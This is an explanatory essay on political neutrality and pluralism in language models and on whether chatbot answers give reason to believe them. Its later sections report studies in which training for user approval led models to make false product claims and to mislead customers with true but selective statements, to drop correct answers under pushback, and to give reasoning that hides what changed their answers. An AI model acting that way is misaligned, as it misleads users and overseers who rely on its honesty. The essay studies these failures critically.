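When the evidence has settled a question, giving the rejected answer equal standing is false balance. When a factual question is still open, such as what dark matter consists of, a fair answer describes the main candidates and how well the evidence supports each, which rarely means giving them equal space. In a dispute about values, such as whether the state should ever execute murderers, people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what to do. An assistant that picks a side in such a dispute is promoting its own values or its developer's.

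Many political questions mix facts and values. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang et al., 2026) studies neutrality only on value questions, such as "do you favor carbon taxes?", and leaves out factual ones, such as "is climate change occurring?" An answer about carbon taxes should present both sides' priorities, but it shouldn't treat climate change as a matter of opinion.

It's harder to say who decides which questions are settled. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls an answer *correct* if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. It calls an answer *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it.

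Because of the "or" in each definition, an answer can qualify through popularity alone, without evidence. In a 2012 survey for the US National Science Foundation, about a quarter of Americans said that the Sun goes around the Earth. A quarter of the population is surely a significant swath, so this answer would count as reasonable. In 1500 it might even have counted as correct. The definitions would work better if opinion mattered only where the evidence leaves a question open. Sorensen and colleagues may intend this, since they introduce the idea of a reasonable answer for questions with no established correct one.

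In practice, developers decide which questions to treat as settled when they write guidelines and train their models, and researchers do so when they choose test questions. These decisions can be controversial too. For example, some people think the evidence has settled whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs, and others think the question is still open. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model could state how much support or certainty each answer has, though they note that models at the time were bad at this. Stating this would at least limit the harm when someone wrongly treats a question as settled or open.

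### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can reflect a range of views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with a city where 50% of people want many more car-free streets, 30% want more but with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

A model with *Overton pluralism* presents all three positions in one answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model with *steerable pluralism* answers faithfully from one viewpoint on request, as in the role-play discussed earlier. If a user tells it to put access for people with limited mobility first, its answer should follow from that priority. A model with *distributional pluralism* gives each position as often as people hold it, so over many runs about half its answers would favour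 many more car-free streets. In symbols,

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where P_M is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x, and P_H is the share of people in population g who give that answer.

Distributional pluralism is useful for tasks like testing a survey before paying people to take it, but it's poorly suited to answering individual users. A model that matched the 2012 survey would tell about one user in four that the Sun orbits the Earth. Even on a question of values, each user would get only one view, chosen more or less at random. Overton pluralism suits advice better because each user sees the alternatives.

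All three depend on whose views the model is supposed to reflect. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose option A. A model that reverses the two figures still correctly predicts that half of the whole population chooses A, but it's badly wrong about both groups.

### Coverage and validity

To score an Overton-pluralistic answer, Wu and Bodhwani compare the set of views the model gives, O_M, with the set of views that people actually support or regard as defensible, O_H:

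Coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H|

Validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|

Suppose people hold five views on a question. The model gives four views, three of which match. Coverage is 3/5 = 0.60 and validity is 3/4 = 0.75. If the model then adds six more views and only one of them matches, coverage rises to 0.80 but validity falls to 0.40. A user who reads all ten will see four of the five views people hold, mixed with six that nobody holds.

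Someone has to judge when two differently worded views are the same, so that paraphrases aren't counted twice. Neither number measures truth. If O_H comes from a survey, it includes popular falsehoods, and a model that omits them scores lower on coverage. These measures therefore make sense only for questions that the evidence hasn't settled.

### Whether people feel represented

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of Overton pluralism so far. The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were on politics and 45 were on broader topics such as work, religion and family. Each participant took three questions. For each one, they wrote down their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight models represented it,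 and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group rates it at least 4 on average. A model's OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions. On gun control, for example, o4-mini covered two of six viewpoints, for a score of 0.33, and the other seven models covered none.

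After adjustment for question difficulty, the average score was 0.39, ranging from 0.350 for Gemma 3-27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score to only 0.687. The models also often missed the most common view. With each viewpoint weighted by the number of people who held it, only DeepSeek V3 beat a hypothetical answer that satisfied just the largest group on every question.

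The scores probably make the models look worse than they are. About 60 people answered each question, and the method split them into as many as 19 groups, or about three people each. Some groups had only one member. On universal basic income, DeepSeek V3 covered one viewpoint of six, and only one participant (1.7%) held it. An answer that fully represented 19 groups might also be too long to read. On the other hand, the score measures only coverage, so inventing views that nobody holds doesn't lower it.

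The models' rankings depended heavily on the subject. DeepSeek V3 came first on the broader questions but last on the political ones, where o4-mini came first. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their political results with an earlier study of perceived slant. Models with higher OvertonScores tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41), but with only seven models, this could easily be chance.

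Because human surveys are expensive, the researchers tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings on the political questions. The model received each participant's written view and examples of their ratings of other answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 points from using the average of the participant's other ratings as the prediction.

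The reported correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated rankings of models is less impressive than it sounds, because each comparison replaced the human ratings of just one model and kept the real ratings for the other seven. If we rank all eight models by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh and the judge ranked first. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. The judge later gave GPT-5.1 a score of 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.188, but it would be unwise to rely much on either score.

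### Training a model to give more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models so that they cover more views without being asked. The model first learns from examples to list views and then summarise them. During reinforcement learning, a separate program pairs each listed view with at most one view from a reference set. The model earns up to 1.5 points for the share of reference views it covers, up to 0.3 for not repeating itself, and up to 0.2 for using the right format.

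The reward for not repeating itself made the model's answers level off in length during training; without it they kept getting longer, because more text gave more chances of a match. Neither version rewards validity, so the model isn't penalized for presenting a view that nobody holds, as long as it differs from the others.

Fu and colleagues' own test scores how strongly an answer implies each reference view. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B scored 27.3 when they asked it for several perspectives and 47.2 after training. GPT-5.4, a far larger model, scored 39.2 with the same request. But the training and test data come from the same source, and a language model wrote the reference views before people reviewed them, so part of the gain may come from learning what that model's lists look like.

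The gains were smaller on an adapted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.337 to 0.428, a little below GPT-5.4's 0.441, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B rose only from 0.326 to 0.359. As before, an automated judge produced the scores. The method changes what small models write, but nobody has yet shown that people with minority views feel better represented by the result.

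### How answers narrow

Research on opinion distributions began mostly with multiple-choice surveys. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues (2023) took 1,498 questions from US opinion polls and compared models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Training on human feedback moved models toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people and made the models' opinions more uniform. One model expressed over 99% approval of Joe Biden. The models tested are now obsolete, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the survey as one of two widely used tests of distributional pluralism.

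Sorensen and colleagues also found that post-training can reduce distributional pluralism. One likely reason is that training on ratings usually fits a model to an average preference and treats disagreement among raters as noise.

Later work found similar narrowing in open-ended writing. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Models from different companies converged on the same ideas, so switching between them may not give a user much more variety. Newer methods, such as the one in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), compare models' outputs with individual human responses to find what the models leave out, including kinds of events and relationships in stories.

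Standard measures can understate the problem. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which 70%, 20% and 10% of people choose three answers, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The usual distance between the two distributions is

½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)| = ½ (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1,

which looks small, although the model never gives an answer that one person in ten would choose.

Some narrowing is harmless or even good. A model should always say that the Earth orbits the Sun, even though a quarter of some population disagrees. On questions of value, the danger is that millions of people hear the same side, or the same framing of both sides. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that the range of views can also shrink for an individual user when the model knows what that user believes.

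### Statements that both sides accept

A model can look for common ground in a group instead of listing its members' views. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) built a system for this, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in an election and shows the group the winning statements. The members then write criticisms, and the system revises the statement.

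In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the discussion. The margin is modest, but the mediators were people trying to do the same task.

A statement that everyone endorses may still describe a disagreement poorly. People who argue about car-free streets might all accept "The city should make its streets safe and accessible", but that statement leaves out what they disagree about. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, a system designed to reach agreement won't necessarily preserve the full range of disagreement, so researchers should measure both the agreement it reaches and how much of that range it preserves.

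Stray and colleagues look for agreement about the answer instead of the issue. They define a neutral response as one that both sides approve of as much as possible and about equally. They first keep only responses for which no alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less. From these they choose the one with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval scores. Without the first step, they could choose a refusal that both sides hated equally, since its gap would be zero.

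They tested this on 20 divisive US issues with 7,434 people. The prompts came from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry. Each participant rated one response on each of four issues, without knowing which model wrote it. Five models gave default answers, and GPT-5.4 wrote one-sided answers and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side. The table gives average approval, from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

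| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Approval fell surprisingly little, by about six points on each side, when people got a balanced answer instead of one that agreed with them. It fell much more on some issues, including by 26% among conservatives on abortion. Balance alone isn't enough, because the gap in approval between the two sides was small for Grok, yet both sides liked its answers less than the balanced one.

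Approval measures how much people trust an answer, and they may trust one that doesn't deserve it. An answer may score higher if it leaves out a true statement that one side dislikes. Stray and colleagues suggest that the need to satisfy opponents will encourage accuracy, because each side will object to the other's false claims, but they haven't tested this. Some participants also rejected the idea of balance, including one who wrote of school vouchers that there "are not two sides of this coin".

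### Company tests and federal rules

Anthropic tests language models for political bias using pairs of prompts that make similar requests from opposing political perspectives. For example, one prompt might ask for an essay arguing that a health care law has worked, and the other for an essay arguing that it has failed. An automated grader checks whether the model puts equal effort into both, whether it acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. In November 2025, the company reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4, according to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness*.

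Claude models did the grading, which is a worry because Claude was also being graded. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. So what counts as "even-handed" depends on the grader. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

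OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* uses realistic prompts to test for several distinct kinds of bias. These include stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, and escalating a user's charged language. The test excludes answers that use web search, where the choice of sources could introduce its own slant.

Stray and colleagues object that the companies' tests consider only the US liberal-conservative divide and don't ask people to rate the answers. They also call the tests proprietary, though Anthropic released its tool as open source. Paired prompts also reward equal treatment even when one side has better evidence. A model asked to defend Copernicus and then Ptolemy should add more warnings to the second essay, so the test's usefulness depends on which topics it includes.

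Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, sets two principles for models that the US government buys. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't slant its answers toward ideological dogmas. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write the principles into contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as model cards.

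The two principles roughly follow the division between facts and values, which is sensible, but the order gives no method for deciding which principle applies to a disputed claim. The only example it gives of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which one side of American politics mostly supports and the other mostly opposes. Critics can reasonably say that the order takes a side while demanding neutrality. A defender could answer that it was responding to an existing slant, and most of the default answers in Stray and colleagues' study did please liberals more.

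### Whether a neutral standpoint exists

Some researchers think true political neutrality is impossible. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite a 2025 position paper by Jillian Fisher and colleagues for this claim. Anyone who describes a dispute has to choose which positions count, what to call them, which comes first and which facts to mention. "Undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" refer to the same people, but neither term is neutral to everyone. Even giving both sides equal space means treating the dispute as two-sided.

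This seems right as an argument against perfect neutrality, but it doesn't show that every answer is equally slanted. The approval gap between the two sides was 12 points for GPT-5.4's default answers and one point for its balanced answers. Someone who thinks neither set is neutral can still say which is closer to neutral. Fisher and colleagues themselves propose ways to approximate neutrality.

Other researchers replace neutrality with a different goal. Sorensen and colleagues concede that pluralism may never be completely neutral, but argue that it can still be fairer than a single answer. Stray and colleagues argue that the purpose of neutrality is to keep an information source legitimate in the eyes of people who disagree. Researchers can measure this legitimacy, but they have to choose which groups to ask, and that choice raises the problem of neutrality again. Equal approval from American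 liberals and conservatives is weak evidence of how an answer would look to someone in India, or to an American who rejects both sides.

These replies work only for disputes that the evidence leaves open. An assistant can say that the Earth orbits the Sun without finding a neutral standpoint between Copernicus and Ptolemy, and looking for one would not make it fairer.

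## Whether a fluent answer gives a reason to believe it

The fluency of a language model's answer gives little reason to believe it. Suppose a man asks an assistant whether two of his medicines are safe to take together, and it replies in several clear paragraphs that they are. If a stranger explained drug interactions that well, he would have some reason to believe her, because people who can do this have usually studied the subject. But a language model can write equally clear paragraphs about a drug that doesn't exist. By Bayes' rule, fluency supports an answer only to the extent that true answers are more likely to be fluent than false ones, and a model's false answers are nearly as likely to be fluent as its true ones.

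### Vouching for a claim

One reason to believe what a person says is that she vouches for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes asserting as claiming that something is the case. Philosophers often add that an asserter presents a proposition as true, but someone who is only guessing does that too. An influential view, which Marsili discusses in *The definition of assertion*, is that an asserter commits herself to the truth of the proposition. A pharmacist who says "Those two are safe together" should be able to say how she knows, and should take the claim back if she learns that it is wrong. She could lose her licence over a bad enough mistake, so her customer can expect her to be careful.

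Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can assert anything. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take the idea seriously. First, being informative is arguably part of an assistant's function, since people wouldn't use it as they do if it weren't informative often enough. Second, researchers already assume that assistants present some sentences as fact, because they call a false sentence of that kind a hallucination but don't use the word for a false sentence in a story the user asked for. Third, assistants behave much as people expect an asserter to. They defend and explain their claims, mostly avoid contradicting them, and withdraw them when someone shows that they are wrong.

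Research on sycophancy weakens the point about behaviour. A small Llama model withdrew correct answers nearly every time a user pushed back, whether or not the user gave a reason. A pharmacist who withdrew correct answers that readily would not be honouring a commitment.

Some objections to the idea that chatbots can make assertions depend on whether models understand, believe or intend anything, which is still an open question. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, rely more on the social side of assertion. They argue that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and that the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A base model fails the first requirement, and a model trained further for correctness may meet it but still fails the second.

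As Williams and Bayne explain, others can sanction a speaker in this sense only if they track her credibility, she is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for her. Users can track a chatbot's credibility, and training on ratings makes a model sensitive to it in a way. But a bad reputation harms only something that has interests. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to mark its readings wrong. The thermometer responds to criticism, but we wouldn't call pressing the button a sanction.

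Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same conclusion from the ethics of conversation. He argues that a cooperative speaker has "discursive respect" for her partner, a disposition to take proper account of his conversational goals and act accordingly. Someone who benefits from this respect ought to return it, since otherwise he is free-riding. Almotahari holds that nobody owes this respect to present-day language models, and he concludes that they don't have it themselves and so can't be cooperative speakers. He adds that when people assert things successfully, they pass on knowledge through cooperation, so a system that can't cooperate can't assert.

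The argument depends heavily on the claim that nobody owes models this respect. Someone who thinks a model does take her goals into account could deny that claim or say that only beings with moral standing are owed respect in return. Almotahari anticipates a version of this reply, in which models have a "quasi-respect" that plays the same role without the moral status. He answers that conferring this status is essential to what respect does. But someone asking about his medicines may care only whether the assistant answers reliably, and a disposition without moral status could be enough for that.

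### Who answers for the claim

Perhaps somebody else vouches for what the chatbot writes. Williams and Bayne describe an example from Philip Nickel, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. He is responsible for the request even though she speaks for him. In the same way, a company might assert things through its chatbot.

This account works best when an organisation has agreed in advance to stand by whatever the system produces, as when a police department uses one to issue traffic fines. It is less plausible for a general-purpose assistant, since nobody at the company has seen the sentence or knows whether it is true. Butlin and Viebahn raise a further difficulty, which Williams and Bayne endorse. Treating the chatbot as only transmitting somebody's words, like an actor reading from a script, leaves out how much it contributes. But if it is free to speak on the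 company's behalf, it is making its own claims about what the company thinks, and the original objections apply again.

*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also rejects the proxy account. A speaker who misinforms someone is responsible *to that person*, and the paper argues that treating chatbots as proxies doesn't establish this relation. It concludes that either chatbots don't really speak, or people need a broader notion of responsibility that can apply to the chatbot itself.

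The law has sometimes applied the ordinary notion of responsibility to what chatbots say. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal didn't have to decide whether chatbots assert anything. But a speaker is also responsible for explaining how they know what they say. The passenger couldn't ask anyone for that explanation, because nobody had thought they knew the rule the chatbot stated.

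Mallory (2023) argues that people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a prop, much as a cardboard box can be a fire engine. Williams and Bayne object that, on his view, chatbots and calculators differ only in how good they are as props. They propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters", which have some of the abilities that assertion requires, and have them only partly. They think a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" is similar, though with a different mix of abilities.

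These abilities do seem to come in degrees, but which ones are missing matters more for deciding what to believe. The toddler has a poor grasp of language and of her parents' minds, but she was at the zoo. A chatbot has an excellent command of language, but it may not have seen what it describes and may have nothing to lose if it is wrong.

### The charge that chatbots bullshit

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshitting from lying. A liar has to keep track of what she thinks is true in order to say something else, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. A student who hasn't done the reading but wants to sound knowledgeable may say several true things in a seminar and still be bullshitting.

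Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that the same is true of chatbots. They distinguish *soft* bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from *hard* bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. Their main argument is roughly as follows.

1. Speech or text that someone or something produces with indifference to its truth is soft bullshit.
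2. Developers design ChatGPT to produce convincing, human-like text, and not to represent the world.
3. A system with this design, which cannot itself care about truth, is indifferent to the truth of what it produces.
4. So ChatGPT's output is soft bullshit, including the true parts.

They are more cautious about hard bullshit, because they aren't confident that chatbots have intentions. But if a system's design can give it intentions, they think ChatGPT may produce hard bullshit, since its design makes it appear to care about truth. They also object to the word "hallucination", which suggests that a model tries to perceive the world and occasionally fails.

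The second premise was already questionable in 2024. It comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy when applied to base models, and it leaves out post-training when applied to assistants. When post-training uses a program to check a model's answers to mathematics problems and reward only the right ones, convincing prose alone gets no reward. In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) argues that language models can bullshit but, with suitable guardrails, don't have to.

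Hicks and colleagues could reply that a reward for correct answers doesn't make a model care about them. That may be true, but the third premise conflates not caring about the truth with making statements that don't depend on it. A thermometer doesn't care about the temperature, but its reading depends on the temperature, so nobody calls the reading bullshit. A reader mainly needs to know whether a model's statements depend on what is true, and researchers can test this.

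OpenAI compared two models on SimpleQA. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini almost never declined. If it had declined 52% of the questions at random, it would have been right on about 12% and wrong on about 36%. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only a rough indication, but the newer model seems to have declined mostly where it would have been wrong. That would be hard to do if its answers had no connection to the truth.

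The charge is more convincing where nobody checks what is said. A salesman whose employer audits his price quotes but not his remarks about quality may be careful about prices and bullshit about quality. A model could similarly learn to be accurate about code, which can be tested by running it, and to write whatever sounds good about the merits of a sofa.

### An index of indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured something close to this. For each statement, they recorded an internal belief p, the probability that a model gives to the statement being true when it answers a multiple-choice question, and an explicit claim y, which is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false. Their Bullshit Index is

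BI = 1 − |r|, where r = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σₚ] · √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the average belief for statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σₚ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, q is the share of statements it claims are true, and r is the correlation between belief and claim.

Suppose an assistant in a phone shop thinks two phones each have a 0.9 probability of being waterproof and two others each have a probability of 0.1. If it tells customers that only the first two are waterproof, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it calls one phone from each pair waterproof, r is 0 and the index is 1. If it always says the opposite of what it believes, r is −1 and the index is again 0. This agrees with Frankfurt, since a consistent liar's statements depend on her beliefs. If it calls the first two phones and one of the others waterproof, r is about 0.58 and the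 index about 0.42.

The formula is undefined for an assistant that calls all four phones waterproof, because there is then no μ₀ to compare, even though that would be the plainest case of indifference. It also measures how much the model's claims depend on its own beliefs, which may be wrong, so a model that sincerely repeats a common misconception scores no worse.

Liang and colleagues used a simulated shop with 1,200 scenarios. In each, a customer wanted a certain feature, and the researchers controlled what the assistant could see about whether the cheapest product had it. They compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

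| What the assistant could see | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information on the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. The model's internal beliefs didn't get noticeably worse, so it was apparently reporting the truth less faithfully even though it could still identify it about as well. Meanwhile, more than 80% of its answers now received the top satisfaction rating.

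The training also made *paltering* more common and more harmful. Paltering means misleading someone with true statements, as when an adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risk. A paltering answer lowered the study's measure of how well customers' decisions turned out by 0.49 before the training and by 0.89 afterwards. After the training, it did more harm than a claim with no support.

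Liang and colleagues' result mainly adds to the evidence that training on approval is risky, because their reward was for satisfaction and not for accuracy. Although their abstract puts the finding broadly, it does not show that post-training in general makes models bullshit. The models are also small and old. The study uses a token probability to measure belief, so it faces the difficulties that Keeling and Street raised about reading credences from token probabilities.

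Another language model labelled all the assistant's answers. For the table, it only had to identify what the assistant had claimed about the feature, but recognising paltering or empty rhetoric takes more judgment. Its labels for these kinds of language matched the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, but the judges hardly agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

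Asking models to reason step by step before answering made their answers more likely to contain empty rhetoric and paltering. Every kind of bullshit in the study also increased when the prompt told a model to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests, which is roughly the position of many company chatbots. In that setting, unsupported claims rose by about 26 percentage points for both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

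### A guess, a memory and a proof

Even an answer that depends on the truth may not amount to knowledge. Philosophers agree that knowledge takes more than a true belief, since someone who picks the winning lottery numbers didn't know them. They disagree about what else it takes. Reliabilists, following Alvin Goldman, hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On reason-based accounts, the believer must have good reasons for it that she could call on. (Justification isn't always enough either. A woman who reads the right time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago has a good reason and a true belief, but most philosophers deny that she knows the time.)

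Whether models have beliefs is disputed, but we can ask whether an answer would be justified if the model believed it. Suppose a model has no information about an obscure chemist's birthday, writes "3 May" and happens to be right. On both accounts this is a lucky guess, because the process is wrong about 364 times out of 365 and the model has no reason to prefer 3 May to any other date. The reader can't tell this from the sentence, which looks just like one about a birthday the model has learned.

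Now suppose the model answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia. For a reliabilist, this answer is justified if a reliable process produced it, but how reliable the process is depends on how we describe it. This is known as the generality problem. Models rarely get the capitals of well-known countries wrong, so "recalling capitals" is very reliable. "Answering factual questions" is much less so, and "repeating what many texts agree on" also produces popular misconceptions. The same network does all three, so a reliabilist has to say which description counts before she can say whether the answer is justified. A user who knows only a model's overall accuracy has the same difficulty.

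Reason-based accounts have a different problem with Canberra, because the model may have no reason to offer except that it learned this answer. Most people are in the same position, since they know the capital of Australia but have forgotten where they read it. Defenders of these accounts often allow that seeming to remember something is a reason. The counterpart in a model might be the internal signals that help predict whether it will be right, if it uses them.

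In the last case, a model writes a proof in a formal language and a proof assistant accepts it. A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, that checks each step against fixed rules. The model may have found the steps by trial and error or by imitating other proofs, but that no longer matters to the reader, because the proof assistant is reliable and the proof is itself a conclusive reason to believe the result.

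Someone must still check that the formal statement means what the reader thinks it means. A mathematician may want a proof that for every number n there is a prime greater than n. If the formal statement omits "greater than n", the program will accept the number 2 as an answer for every n.

These cases also show that a reader can gain knowledge from a system that has none. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think the outputs are meaningless, accept that people can gain knowledge from them.

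### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

When a reader can't check an answer, she may ask the model to explain it. The explanation can be a good argument for the answer without being an accurate account of how the model reached it, or the reverse. If she can follow the argument, she can judge it without considering where it came from. If the subject is beyond her, she has to treat the explanation as a sign that the model reached its answer in a sensible way, so it matters whether the explanation describes that process accurately.

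Models often give inaccurate explanations of why they chose an answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right option was always labelled "(A)". The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer in the prompt. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Newer models may mention such influences more often, but *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) found that models' stated reasons still only partly matched their choices.

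People also give plausible explanations that miss the real causes of their choices. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose between identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right and explained their choice by its quality, and none of them mentioned its position. We still learn from people's explanations, partly because we can question them and know roughly when people deceive themselves. Nobody has comparable experience with models, and their behaviour may change with each release.

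Citations have a similar weakness. A numbered link after a sentence looks like the reason the model wrote it, but sometimes the linked page doesn't support the sentence at all. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang (2023) examined four search engines that write answers with citations. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they followed. In a study of medical questions in *Nature Communications* (2025), Kevin Wu and colleagues found that the cited sources didn't support about 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search. Both studies used systems that are now out of date, so unsupported statements may well be less common now.

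A model may also write a sentence from memory and then find a page that agrees with it. The citation then misleads readers about where the sentence came from, but they can still open the page and check whether it supports the claim, which is what they need from a citation for most purposes.

### Instruments, encyclopedias and experts

People get most of their beliefs from others, and philosophers disagree about what justifies this. Some, following David Hume, hold that a listener needs evidence that the speaker is reliable. Others, following Thomas Reid, hold that a listener may believe speakers by default unless there is reason to doubt them. The default is easier to defend if speakers take responsibility for what they say. If chatbots don't, or do so only in a very weak sense, it is safer for a reader to follow Hume and look for evidence that they are reliable.

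Instruments meet that rule without asserting anything. Edward Craig distinguishes an *informant*, who tells someone something, from an *indicator*, from which someone can tell something. Almotahari uses this distinction and suggests that language models may be like reliable clocks. Mallory also argues that chatbots can give people knowledge much as scientific instruments do.

Comparing a chatbot to a thermometer explains how a system with no beliefs could be a source of knowledge. But unlike a thermometer, which measures one quantity within a stated range, a chatbot accepts any question and answers in the same confident style whether or not it is good at the subject. Its answers also lean towards what users suggest, whereas a thermometer's reading doesn't depend on what the nurse expects.

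An encyclopedia has editors, and all its readers see the same article. If the entry on a medicine is wrong, a pharmacist may notice and have it corrected for everyone else. A chatbot writes its answer for one person, and usually no expert sees it.

Like an expert and unlike an encyclopedia, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and deal with the details of a particular case. But a layperson who can't assess an expert's reasoning usually relies on the expert's qualifications, record and reputation among colleagues, and a model's test scores are only a partial substitute for these. Passing a medical exam is good evidence that a human candidate is competent, because no one could pass it without learning a lot that the exam doesn't cover. It is weaker evidence for a model, which may have seen similar questions in training and may lack abilities that every human candidate has.

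Testimony from a model can therefore justify a belief, but the justification comes from what the reader knows about the model's accuracy on that kind of question. If the model is right 95% of the time on the capitals of countries and 60% of the time on the side effects of rare drugs, the reader should be about 95% sure of its answer about a capital and 60% sure of its answer about a side effect, even if the second answer is better written.

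### Why readers trust too much

Readers seem to be bad at making this adjustment. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people the answers that models gave to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the explanations that models write by default, people overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

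When Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations so that the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely answers were to be right and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So some of the problem lies in how assistants write, which developers can change. But the change helps only to the extent that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Users may also prefer an assistant that sounds sure, as the top ratings for the misleading shop assistant suggest, and this could discourage developers from making the change.

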